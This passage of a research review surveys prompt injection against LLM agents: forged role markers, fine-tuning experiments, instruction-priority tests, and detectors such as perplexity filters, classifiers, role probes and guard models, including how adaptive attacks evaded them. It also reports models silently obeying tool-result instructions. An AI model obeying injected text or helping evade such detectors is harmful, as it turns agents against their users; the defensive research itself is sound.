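Here *n* is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", *r* is 1 if a genuine start marker precedes it, and *f* is 1 if an imitation precedes it. Each is 0 otherwise. The constant *κ* gives more weight to recent tokens, *β* sets the weight of the structure, and *η*, between 0 and 1, sets how much an imitation counts.

If a conversation can have at most 100 tokens, the proof sets *β* to 200*κ*. Suppose a genuine tool message has its role name at position 10, and an attacker has put an imitation marker inside the message, with the word "user" at position 50. The genuine role name scores 10*κ* + 400*κ* = 410*κ*. If *η* is 0, the forged one scores 50*κ* + 200*κ* = 250*κ*, and the model correctly reads "tool". If *η* is 1, the forged one scores 450*κ*, and the model reads "user".

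In training data without imitation markers, *f* is always 0. Every value of *η* then gives the same results, so training does not favor the correct rule over one that accepts imitations. The same network can also do well on this data without using markers, by scoring each word on how much more common it is in user messages than in tool results and averaging the scores of nearby words. The table shows where each rule fails when a tool result contains an injection.

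| Rule | No injection | User-style text only | Forged markers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Trust any marker | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Trust only genuine markers | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The entries for the two marker rules are proven for every conversation up to the maximum length. The entries for the content rule hold with high probability if the two kinds of text differ enough. The proofs cover what a network can compute, but they don't establish which rule it will learn.

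To study the learning itself, Edelman and colleagues trained a toy model with two layers on artificial conversations. User messages and tool results were random sequences that used the same tokens at different frequencies, and the right reply depended on which of the two had come before. Training had three stages:

1. Most of the text had no markers, and a tenth had markers made of ordinary tokens. This imitated web text.
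2. All conversations had genuine reserved tokens, as in chat training.
3. Half of the conversations also contained messages with content typical of the wrong role, while the correct replies still followed the true role. This imitated training against injections in prose.

After the second stage, the model handled clean conversations and forged markers well but failed on user-style content in a tool result. It attended almost only to nearby content. After the third stage, it handled misleading content well but now failed on forged markers, because its attention had moved to role names at the start of messages, whether or not the marker before them was real. Injections that combined user-style content with forged markers worked throughout, becoming only slightly less effective.

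The first stage taught the model that imitation markers identify the speaker, and the last two stages contained no such markers, so they never penalised the model for accepting one. Real models also see a lot of labelled dialogue on the web before their chat training, but their later training is far more varied than the toy model's. The experiment shows how training against one cue can shift a model to relying on another, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

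### Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against one cue

Edelman and colleagues looked for the same shift in a full-sized model. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to answer "who said what" questions correctly despite misleading content, and another to do so despite forged markers. All the test injections used designs that the researchers had left out of training. The table shows the share of correct answers.

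| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist new injections of the kind it had trained on, but barely improved against the other kind. Training against misleading content helped against forged markers in some foreign formats but not in Qwen's own, and training against forged markers did not help against misleading content.

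The second copy learned to ignore marker formats it had never seen in training, which is encouraging. Edelman and colleagues accept that developers may remove role spoofing from future models by adding such examples to the training data. They consider this solution brittle because the model may still not learn the correct rule, and an attacker may find a cue that the examples leave out. The test covers only one model and its answers to questions about speakers, not its use of tools.

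### Does style dominate, or does the mixture vary?

Ye and colleagues conclude that style generally outweighs markers, whereas Edelman and colleagues find that different models rely on different mixtures of cues. The disagreement is narrower than this suggests, because Ye and colleagues also found that plain statements about the speaker raise Userness and that position largely determines what counts as a system message. Both teams agree that models give the genuine markers too little weight.

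They do disagree about how generally style dominates. Gemini 3.6 Flash is evidence against Ye and colleagues' view, because misleading content does not regularly fool it, as it would if style always dominated. The four models in Ye and colleagues' Userness comparison are all open-weight, and developers of commercial models may have done more training against injections in prose. The toy model suggests that such training would make a model rely more on structure. This would explain Gemini's results, but Google has not published the training data needed to confirm it.

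The methods also measure different things. A probe reads a vector in the middle of the model, while a "who said what" question tests the model's final answer. A model could wrongly represent a sentence as user text in one layer and still name the right speaker in its answer.

### Position, role and label

A system message usually comes first, has the system role and reads like a policy, so comparing it with a user message can't show which of these matters. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated the three by keeping each instruction's wording the same while changing its place in the conversation, its chat role or its written label. Their 1,080 scenarios contained conflicting instructions, such as different ways to capitalise the same field name. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without reasoning, and used code to score almost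 1.9 million replies.

The order of two conflicting instructions had a large effect on which one the models followed. Among replies that followed either instruction, 72 to 95 percent followed the first when both were in the same message, but only 23 to 63 percent did when they were in separate messages. All the Qwen 3 models tended to follow the later message. This helps attackers, because an agent usually reads a web page or email after it has received its instructions.

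The system role gave less protection than its rank implies. An operator's instruction at the start lost most conflicts with later instructions on every Qwen model, but won 63 and 76 percent of them on the two gpt-oss models. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the operator's instruction did worse in the real system message than as the same labelled text in a user message, by 6 to 49 points on every model. The role may not be the only cause, because these chat templates also put the tool descriptions in the system message (or the developer message on gpt-oss).

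Balp-Straffon and colleagues likewise found that putting an instruction in the system role can make a model more or less likely to obey it. They gave eight models two conflicting instructions and measured how often the models obeyed the system instruction when it was in the system message, and how often they obeyed it when both instructions were in the user's message. Using the system role raised obedience by 45 points on Gemma-4-31B and lowered it by 29 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

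Models often followed instructions in a tool result over the user's, even without any forgery. When the two disagreed, gpt-oss-120b followed the user in 69 percent of the replies that followed either, and Qwen3-14B without reasoning did so in 53 percent. The instructions were harmless, and the tool had read a configuration file, which is a reasonable place to look for such settings, so these figures are not attack success rates. Users would rarely have learned of the conflict, since at most 3 percent of the replies showed signs of mentioning it.

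Laddha and colleagues also gave each instruction a written priority number and told the models that lower numbers take precedence. Reasoning improved compliance in most of the Qwen models, but no model followed even two levels of priority in at least 95 percent of its usable replies. Similar lapses are likely when an operator writes each text's origin into the prompt and relies on the model to act on it.

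### What removing structural cues can achieve

A check for forged markers and role prefixes removes cues that models use to decide who is speaking. Imitation markers misled models even when they surrounded random web text, and the prefix "User:" made the internal representation of a command more like that of a user's command. Such a check could become more valuable as developers train models to resist injections in prose. The copy of Qwen3.5-27B that resisted all misleading content still failed every time on forged markers in Qwen's own format, which an exact-match check would catch.

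Markers from other models' chat templates also fooled the original Qwen model every time, so the check's list should include them. A longer list would produce more false alarms, and it would still miss text that names the user in an ordinary sentence instead of a label.

A structural check cannot detect an injection that only imitates the way the user writes. Fabricated reasoning also needs no markers, padding or role prefixes, and its effect depends largely on short, clipped sentences that also occur in honest notes. In the agent experiment by Ye and colleagues, the injected text was in a part of the page that browsers do not display. Software that passes on only visible text would have removed it, but would not remove the same text from the body of an email.

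Some role confusion involves no attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as one. A check on outside input doesn't cover this text, because the model wrote it.

None of these experiments measures how much a structural check would reduce successful attacks on a commercial agent. The AgentDojo attack by Edelman and colleagues combined forged structure with user-style text, and they did not publish a success rate for the same attack without its markers. Their "who said what" results suggest that removing the markers would protect Gemini 3.6 Flash more than GPT-5.4. An operator can measure the check's effect by running the same injections through an agent with the check on and off, then letting an attacker rewrite the ones the check stopped.

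## Tests of automatic detectors of odd structure

### Filters for patterns and characters

The simplest detectors take a few lines of code. One searches for role labels at the start of a line, and another measures the longest run of blank lines or repeated characters. A filter for invisible characters can use Unicode categories, since most of these characters are classed as control or formatting characters. The filter needs exceptions for tabs, line breaks and the joiners in Persian words and emoji, which belong to the same categories. It also needs a short list of the few invisible characters that belong to other categories.

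An operator can estimate such a filter's false positive rate by running it on harmless tool results and counting the alarms. If it raises no alarms on *n* independent results, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 results without an alarm. The false negative rate is harder to estimate because it depends on who is attacking. A filter for role prefixes would have missed all 13 résumé injections that Akdemir and Levy printed, but the most successful teams in the LLMail-Inject contest forged markers or role tags.

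There is little evidence on padding. The closest test is in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), where one attack puts a special character, such as a line break or a tab, before the injected instruction. Liu and colleagues scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how well the model performed the attacker's task. On GPT-4, the average was 0.66 with the special character and 0.62 without it. Any sensible limit on filler would allow a single line break, and they did not test long runs, so it is unclear from their result whether forty blank lines would help an attacker more than one. Until someone measures this, operators can at least base the limit on their own traffic, for example by choosing a length that only one harmless message in a thousand exceeds.

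An attacker who knows about a filter can also work around it. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested this on StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to keep instructions and data apart with special delimiters. Both delete these delimiters from outside data. Jia and colleagues forged new ones from the remaining tokens whose vectors were most similar to those of the deleted delimiters. The forgeries mainly helped attackers who could already run an automated search on the model. In attacks optimised by such a search, they raised the average score from 0.80 to 1.00 against StruQ and from 0.24 to 0.46 against SecAlign on one benchmark. In a handwritten attack, they made little difference, and scores were 0.09 or less with or without them.

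### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a language model gave every token in a text a probability of 1 in 10, the text's perplexity would be 10. A detector flags texts whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold, on the assumption that injecting text into a passage makes its tokens harder to predict.

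Suppose an event listing has 100 tokens. Ninety each have a probability of 1 in 10, and the other ten, a string of stray symbols, each have a probability of 1 in 1,000. The whole listing has a perplexity of about 16, so a detector with a threshold of 20 would not flag it. Windowed perplexity divides the text into short windows and compares the perplexity of each with the threshold. A ten-token window that contains only the symbols has a perplexity of 1,000 and would be flagged.

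The formula also shows why perplexity is a poor test for padding. After a few blank lines in a row, a model usually gives each further one a probability close to 1. Adding 100 such tokens to the listing would lower its perplexity from 16 to about 4. Padding would therefore make the symbols harder to detect when perplexity is computed over the whole text, though the windowed version would still find them.

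Researchers first proposed perplexity filters, which flag text that a language model rates as improbable, to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested two such filters on prompt injection, using probabilities from an open model, Llama-2-13b-chat. They used seven language tasks, each of which served both as the user's task and as the attacker's. The injected text combined line breaks, a false notice that the user's task was complete, an order to disregard earlier instructions, and the attacker's task. For each task, they chose a threshold that flagged at most 1 percent of 100 clean texts. On new clean texts, the false positive rates were 0 to 4 percent, but both filters missed most of the injections.

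| User's task | Missed by perplexity | Missed by windowed perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate sentences | 77% | 40% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 83% | 57% |
| Summarising | 97% | 75% |
| Judging sentiment | 100% | 94% |
| Correcting grammar | 100% | 99% |
| Finding hate speech | 100% | 99% |
| Finding spam | 100% | 99% |

On average, perplexity missed about 94 percent of the injections and windowed perplexity missed about 80 percent. Liu and colleagues explain that text containing an injection still reads well, so its perplexity stays low. The windowed version did worst on posts, text messages and sentences with grammatical errors, probably because clean texts of these kinds are already erratic, which raises the threshold.

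A newer model would give different probabilities, but a politely worded request for a travel refund would still have low perplexity. Perplexity may work better for detecting attacks generated by automated searches, which swap one token after another and often produce gibberish.

### Classifiers that learn from past attacks

Many later detectors are small language models trained on examples to tell injections from harmless texts. Jia and colleagues tested one of these, Meta's PromptGuard, on two benchmarks. It caught every injection but also flagged 89 percent of the clean texts in one benchmark and 84 percent in the other, so an assistant that stopped at every flag would rarely finish a task.

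Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested the later PromptGuard2 and four other detectors on harmless text only. They used 3,978 ordinary prompts, then 113 harmless prompts with added words that are common in attack data, such as "override", and then the same 113 prompts with those words removed. The table shows how many of these prompts each detector flagged.

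| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack-related words | The same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that individual words drive the false alarms. This fits the results for ProtectAIv2, where removing the words cut the false alarm rate by 30 percentage points. It fits LakeraGuard less well. That detector still flagged almost half of the prompts without the words, compared with 9 percent of the ordinary prompts, so something else about the 113 prompts must have triggered it. On Deepset, removing the words changed the outcome for about one prompt.

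Models can also learn to treat text as an attack because of its position in the prompt. Li and colleagues put two harmless multiple-choice questions in each prompt and tested models fine-tuned against injection. A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused 6 percent of the first questions and 90 percent of the second. Without this training, the model refused 0.5 percent of the first and 4 percent of the second. Li and colleagues trace such errors to the training data, in which attacks often come late in the prompt, contain delimiters or use stock phrases. If these features predict the label better than the writer's intent does, a model can do well in training by relying on them.

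A structural check also reacts to surface features, but its operator chose those features, can make exceptions and can tell the user which rule the input triggered. A trained classifier usually gives only a score. If it has learned to flag delimiters and blocks a programmer's question about chat templates, the programmer may never find out why.

### Good rankings and badly placed thresholds

Attention Tracker, another detector that Jia and colleagues tested, checks whether a model's internal attention has moved from the intended instruction to an instruction in the data. Its developers evaluated it only by AUC, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen injected text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

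In tests by Jia and colleagues, Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 and no false alarms on both benchmarks, but it missed 69 percent of the injections on one of them. This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If clean texts score between 1 and 3 for suspicion and injected texts between 4 and 8, the order is perfect, but a threshold of 7 carried over from another kind of task would miss most of the injections. An operator needs the false positive and false negative rates at the threshold the software will use.

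Jia and colleagues then attacked the detector. An automated search rewrote the text just before the injected instruction to find wording that lowered the suspicion score and still made the model do the attacker's task. Attention Tracker missed 66 percent of these injections on 50 cases from the first benchmark and all of them on 25 cases from the second. When the search could also change the instruction, the miss rate on the first benchmark's cases rose to 96 percent. Every injection that escaped detection made the model give the attacker's answer.

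The detector ran on a small open model, and the search needed access to the model's internals, so an outsider would find it harder to attack a closed service this way. Still, published detectors have generally done badly against attackers who adjust to them. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks on most of twelve published defences, including PromptGuard, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Such tests are not yet routine. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for evaluating defences, notes that most benchmarks lack a framework for comprehensive evaluation.

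### Comparing the true role with the inferred one

The detector by Edelman and colleagues needs no examples of attacks. The software around the model always has a record of each message's true role. A role probe reads the model's internal vectors to estimate the role that the model has inferred for each token. The detector flags a tool result if the model seems to treat part of it as coming from another source.

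Edelman and colleagues trained probes for two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, on invented conversations in each model's own format. The conversations had a realistic sequence of user messages, replies, tool calls and tool results, but the messages consisted of random tokens, and even the tool names were random. They took eight tokens from tool results and eight from user or assistant messages in each of 86,650 conversations. Each probe learned to separate the two groups using the vectors from all its model's layers.

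Random tokens worked better than any other training text, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that random text has no style or meaning to learn from, so the probe has to learn how the model itself represents a role. Ye and colleagues put identical passages into every role with a similar aim, but they used single messages. Edelman and colleagues used whole conversations, and credit this change with turning an inconsistent research tool into an effective detector.

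A message's score is the highest score of any token in it, so an attacker can't hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text, which would work if the detector averaged the scores. In one example from Edelman and colleagues, the forged user and assistant turns inside a tool result scored high, but the parts that imitated tool output did not. Software could use such scores to remove only the suspicious part of a message, although the researchers did not test this.

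They compared the role probes with three alternatives:

- probes trained in the manner of Ye and colleagues, of which they kept the best of more than 100 versions for each model
- probes trained to tell 400 clean conversations from 400 injected ones, some with forged markers
- probes trained in the same way, but only on injections without forged markers

At false positive rates between 0 and 1 percent, the role probes beat all three. On both models, they caught more than 99 percent of the injections with no false alarms. If anything, the comparison favored the probes based on Ye and colleagues' method, because Edelman and colleagues chose the best version by its results on the test itself. Probes trained only on injections without forged markers did worse than probes trained on injections with and without them.

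The test counted only injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, so the 99 percent is not a share of all injections. This choice makes sense for an operator, who can tolerate missing an attack that the model resists anyway. By the 3/*n* rule, no false alarms in the 2,156 clean runs would be compatible with a rate of about 0.14 percent, and the true uncertainty is larger because many runs used variants of the same few tasks. The researchers also chose the threshold using the test data instead of fixing it beforehand. In another comparison, they used a threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent on those data, and the probes flagged none of 1,000 clean conversations and all of 1,000 injected ones.

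The clean runs were ordinary agent tasks, so it is unclear how the probe would respond to a web page that quotes an interview or an old support chat. A model may read part of such a page as a user's message even when there is no attack. Edelman and colleagues also did not run an automated search for injections that evade the probe. Attention Tracker, which also reads a model's internals, failed that kind of test.

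By design, the probe detects only impersonation. It would miss an email claiming that the head of department has approved a refund if the model correctly identifies the text as an email but treats the claim as true. The probe's training included no labelled tokens from system messages, so its response to a forged system message would need a separate test. The probe requires little extra computation because the model already calculates the vectors it uses. Only whoever runs the model can read those vectors, so customers of a hosted model would have to rely on its provider.

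### Probes in Anthropic's products

Anthropic already uses probes against prompt injection. According to its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, they inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Edelman and colleagues describe them as linear probes that flag injected instructions, a broader task than detecting impersonation.

Anthropic tested the probes with Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. The table shows results for models that reasoned before acting.

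| Setting and model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken without probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
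| Computer use, Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

On Claude Opus 4.8, the probes prevented about 70 percent of otherwise successful attempts in coding but only 28 percent in computer use. On Claude Mythos 5, they made almost no difference in coding but prevented about 44 percent in computer use. Injections may be harder to detect in computer use because the model receives much of its information as images, but the Claude Mythos 5 results do not fit this explanation. The number of broken scenarios sometimes rose with the probes on, probably by chance.

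These reductions are far smaller than the detection rate in the experiment by Edelman and colleagues. Shade's attacks did not have to impersonate anyone, and Shade had improved them through repeated trials. A persistent attacker also benefits from repetition, since 0.18 percent of 8,000 coding attempts against Claude Opus 5 with the probes on is still about 14 successes.

In a separate test of browser use, professional attackers' injections succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 3.7 percent of 1,290 attempts without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. These safeguards combine the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so the test can't show how much the probes contributed. None of these comparisons measures how often the probes flag harmless tool results, which matters because false alarms can interrupt a user's work.

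### False alarms among 100,000 tool results

The usefulness of a structural check depends heavily on its false positive rate. Suppose an assistant processes 100,000 tool results, of which 100 contain an injection. A check catches the 40 injections that have an odd form and misses the 60 in plain prose. If its false positive rate is 0.5 percent, it also flags about 500 results that contain no injection.

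| | Check stops the model | Check lets the text through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 injected results | 40 | 60 |
| 99,900 harmless results | about 500 | about 99,400 |

Only about 7 percent of the stops are justified. For half of them to be justified, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.04 percent. An operator would need about 7,500 harmless results without an alarm to confirm that rate by the 3/*n* rule.

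Avoiding false alarms helps more than catching more injections. If the check caught all 100 injections at the same false positive rate, 17 percent of its stops would be justified. A detector that caught all 100 but flagged 7.4 percent of harmless text, as PromptGuard2 did on ordinary prompts, would raise about 7,400 false alarms, and 1.3 percent of its stops would be justified. If the 40 injections with odd structure all impersonated the user, a role probe that caught them with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would raise about 100 false alarms, and 29 percent of its stops would be justified.

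If the model would have obeyed 30 percent of the 40 injections with odd structure, the structural check causes about 42 false stops for each attack it prevents. If the model would have obeyed only 2 percent, the check causes about 625 false stops for each attack it prevents.

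## Tests of asking a model to check its own input

A developer who can't change the software around a model can still write a structural check as an instruction to the model. The system message of the library's assistant, for example, might tell it to stop and warn the user if its input contains unusual delimiters, long padding or role prefixes. This takes one sentence and may catch oddities that nobody thought to list, but it relies on the same model the attacker is trying to control.

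### Why the check is circular

Write *c* for the request to check, *x* for the outside text and *M* for the model. A self-check produces

verdict = *M*(*c*, *x*)

where *c* and *x* reach the model in one stream of tokens. Every check depends on the text it examines, so this alone is no flaw. A program that counts blank lines gives different results for different emails, but no email can change how the program counts. A language model has no such fixed procedure. It may treat one part of *x* as evidence and another part as an instruction about the verdict. The self-check is therefore reliable only if the model resists *x* while judging it, and the operator wanted a check because the model might not.

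*You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (Willison, 2022) raised this objection to early proposals for screening inputs with a language model. It quotes an injection with one sentence addressed to the main model and another addressed to the detector.

The argument rules out a guarantee, but a self-check may still often work. Many attackers target only the model's main task, and an injected sentence that diverts a summary may not change the model's answer to a yes-or-no question about the same text.

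### What the attacker controls

In the mildest case, the operator's instruction is sound and only the data is hostile. For example, an event listing contains a request for rhyme, while the system message still contains the operator's request to check the input. Careful prompt wording can help here, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that grade texts, cites a benchmark in which the choice of prompt template alone changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still reports success rates of 25 to 46 percent for attacks on the verdicts of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two older models.

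An attacker can also impersonate the operator. Suppose an email contains a forged system message saying that the library has suspended the check. The genuine request is still in the input, so the model has two conflicting instructions and must work out which one the operator wrote. The operator could add that no later message may cancel the check, but this only helps if the model recognises the forgery as part of an email. For instance, Yang and colleagues added a warning to the system message, but it stopped almost none of the forged user turns on Llama-3.1-8B when the markers were reserved tokens.

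The worst case is an instruction that someone altered before it reached the model. An intruder might edit the system prompt file, a downloaded model might come with a modified chat template, or a tool's supplier might rewrite the tool's description after the operator has approved it.

### Why no wording repairs an altered instruction

Suppose a library's operator writes a system prompt *s* with the best possible request to check the input, and an attacker replaces it with *s′*, which lacks the request. A second library's operator wrote *s′* itself because it wanted no check. For the same outside text *x*, the model computes *M*(*s′*, *x*) in both libraries. To do what each operator wants, it would have to stop in the first and continue in the second, but it receives identical tokens and so gives every reply the same probability. The wording of *s* makes no difference because the model never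 receives it, and a more capable model would have the same problem.

A code word does not help either. The operator could tell the model to stop if the word is missing, but an attacker who can rewrite the prompt can delete that instruction too. If a developer instead trained the model to stop unless the word appears in the system prompt, the attacker would leave the word in place and change the rest.

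Some attackers can only add text, for instance in a tool description, so they can't remove the request to check the input. But many chat templates put tool descriptions in the system message, which gives the added text the operator's authority. The model also has no original to compare it with.

Software outside the model can make this comparison. When the operator approves the prompt, template and tool descriptions, the software stores a cryptographic hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. Before each session, it recomputes the hashes and blocks the session if any differ.

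Most tests of self-checks do not include altered instructions. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the instruction prompt, and Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, makes the same assumption about the detector. But the survey of judge models cites a comparison across five models and four tasks in which attacks on the judge's system prompt were on average 15 points more effective than attacks placed in the text being judged.

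### Asking who sent a passage

One self-check is to ask the model who sent a text, rather than whether the text is malicious. Edelman and colleagues had the user quote part of an earlier message and ask the model, "Did I send this to you?" If the model attributes part of a tool result to the user, the software can raise an alarm.

The test covered two open models, with 1,000 conversations in each condition. The table shows how often the model attributed part of a tool result to someone else.

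| Tool result | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0% |
| With an injection | 100% | 100% |
| With an injection that also addressed the question | 0% | 25% |

In wider tests, a model misattributed a passage exactly when it belonged to an injection that had fooled the model. Asking the model where a passage came from therefore measured role confusion very well, as long as the attacker ignored the question. When the injected text addressed the question, the injections still fooled both models, but the check missed three quarters of them on Qwen3.5-27B and almost all of them on Gemma 4 31B.

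The alarm goes off only if the model gives a wrong answer about where a passage came from. With the modified injections, the models mostly answered correctly that the passage came from a tool, but followed its instructions anyway. A correct answer about a text's origin is therefore no evidence that the model will treat the text accordingly. The role probe, which reads the model's internal vectors instead of asking it, flagged all of the modified injections. Self-attribution also takes a lot of compute, because the software has to query the model about each passage separately.

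### Repeating a secret phrase

Known-answer detection avoids asking for an opinion. It tests whether the outside text distracts a model from a trivial task:

1. The software generates a random phrase, typically seven characters long.
2. It tells a model to repeat the phrase once and ignore the text that follows.
3. It appends the outside text.
4. It searches the reply for the phrase and flags the text if the phrase is missing.

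The rule flags an input *x* if the phrase *k* does not appear in *g*(*d*, *x*), where *g* is the detection model and *d* is the instruction to repeat *k*. The test relies on the model's tendency to follow injected commands. The model should still repeat the phrase when given a harmless newsletter, but an injected command should make it do something else. The attacker can't guess the phrase in advance, and ordinary code checks whether the output contains it.

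Early results were promising. In 2023, Liu and colleagues compared the method on GPT-4 with simply asking the model whether it would allow the text to go to an AI chatbot. They used the same combined attack they had used to test perplexity filters.

| User's task | Plain question: clean texts flagged | Secret phrase: clean texts flagged | Secret phrase: injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 15% | 0% | 1% |
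| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 16% | 0% | 2% |
| Finding duplicate sentences | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Correcting grammar | 23% | 0% | 12% |
| Summarising | 38% | 0% | 3% |
| Finding spam | 83% | 0% | 5% |
| Finding hate speech | 93% | 7% | 3% |

When asked the plain question, GPT-4 missed no injections, but only because it rejected so many texts. It seems to have rejected texts for being unpleasant or suspicious in general, since it did worst on the spam and hate speech data.

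The secret phrase did less well against other attacks. When the injection began with a false notice that the task was complete, the method missed 86 percent of cases in grammar correction, and most of those injections then worked on the main task. It missed none of the injections that followed a line break or tab.

*DataSentinel* later fine-tuned a detection model for this test. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, found that the detection rate can fall to 1.5 percent when attackers know the method, because the phrase and the outside text share one prompt.

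### Guard models on web pages

A guard model is a separate model, or a separate call to the same one, that reads the text first and returns a verdict. It has no tools, and the software running it can limit its reply to yes or no, so fooling it does no direct harm. But its prompt still contains the untrusted text, so an attacker can include instructions aimed at it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test in *BrowseSafe++*. They built 38,675 pairs of web pages, each pair being a page with an injection and a copy without it. Most of the injections came from live websites that a browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Sixteen models each judged 18,350 test pages in three text formats without knowing the user's task.

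The table gives the range across the formats for six of these models and for BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector that the researchers trained on other pairs from the collection. The miss rates were calculated from the published accuracies and false positive rates. The miss rates for Claude Opus 5.5 are approximate because it refused to judge some pages.

| Model | Injected pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
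|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3–4% | 14–15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2–3% | 19–21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1–2% | 21–28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 20–23% | 4–5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2–6% | 67–71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84–89% | 1–6% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2–8% | 1–7% |

Models that caught nearly all the injections also flagged many clean pages. In the earlier example of 100,000 tool results with 100 injections, a guard with GPT-6 Astra's rates would raise about 14,000 false alarms and 96 true ones. The measured miss rates are probably too low. Three language models, including GPT-5.5, voted on which pages contained an injection, so the collection leaves out injections that such models tend to overlook.

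Chen and colleagues labelled each of the 38,675 injections with a single type, and only 212 are labelled as forged delimiters. Others may also contain markers, but the test mainly measures how well models recognise instructions written in prose.

### How the question and the material change the result

In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) planted instructions in legal contracts to influence an AI reviewer, then asked Claude models whom each instruction addressed and what effect it would have. Claude Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms and always scored the altered contract as more suspicious than the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged at most 5 percent of clean contracts but about 70 percent of clean web pages.

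Eleven small open-weight guards did much worse. Several flagged more than three quarters of the clean contracts, and others flagged almost nothing. Heimann and colleagues also wrote 504 single sentences that varied an instruction's purpose and wording independently. Opus's flag rate was 98 points higher for the harmful sentences than for harmless instructions to an AI. The gap was 94 points for Haiku and 28 for the best small guard. The larger models seem to respond to an instruction's purpose, and the small ones mostly to its wording.

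The false positive rates for the Claude models are uncertain because they probably come from small samples. Haiku's rates of 1.67 and 5 percent match one and three contracts out of 60, but no whole number of contracts out of the full collections of 683 and 510, so Haiku probably read only 60 from each. If Opus did too, its true rate could be as high as about 5 percent even though it had no false positives.

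Short texts cause fewer false alarms. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested fast decision models on 125 harmless prompts, 50 of which were technical questions containing security terms. No model with at least 4 billion parameters flagged any of them. A whole web page contains button labels, help texts and other legitimate instructions, so a guard has many more chances to mistake one for an attack.

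Liu used two older open models as guards, giving them the user's request and one tool result and asking whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. With the threshold set for 1 percent false positives, the models caught 54 to 78 percent of injections on two agent benchmarks but only 8 to 15 percent on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code. BIPIA includes injections that change how the assistant answers the user's own question, for example by reversing the text. The question Liu gave the guards doesn't clearly cover these, so a guard may follow its instructions and still miss them.

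### The case for self-checks

A self-check needs no access to the tokenizer or the model's internal vectors, so customers of a hosted model can add one in an afternoon. It can catch injections written in plain prose, and few people who plant text on web pages tailor it to evade a check they have never seen. Willison accepts that for some applications a mitigation that works 95 percent of the time may be enough.

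A model may also recognise an injection that it would otherwise follow. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models a task on each injected page and, in a separate call, asked them to classify the same page. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the injection in the separate call, so stopping at the flag would have prevented it. This is strong evidence for asking in a separate call before the task starts, but it doesn't show that an instruction in the system message to check the input would work as well.

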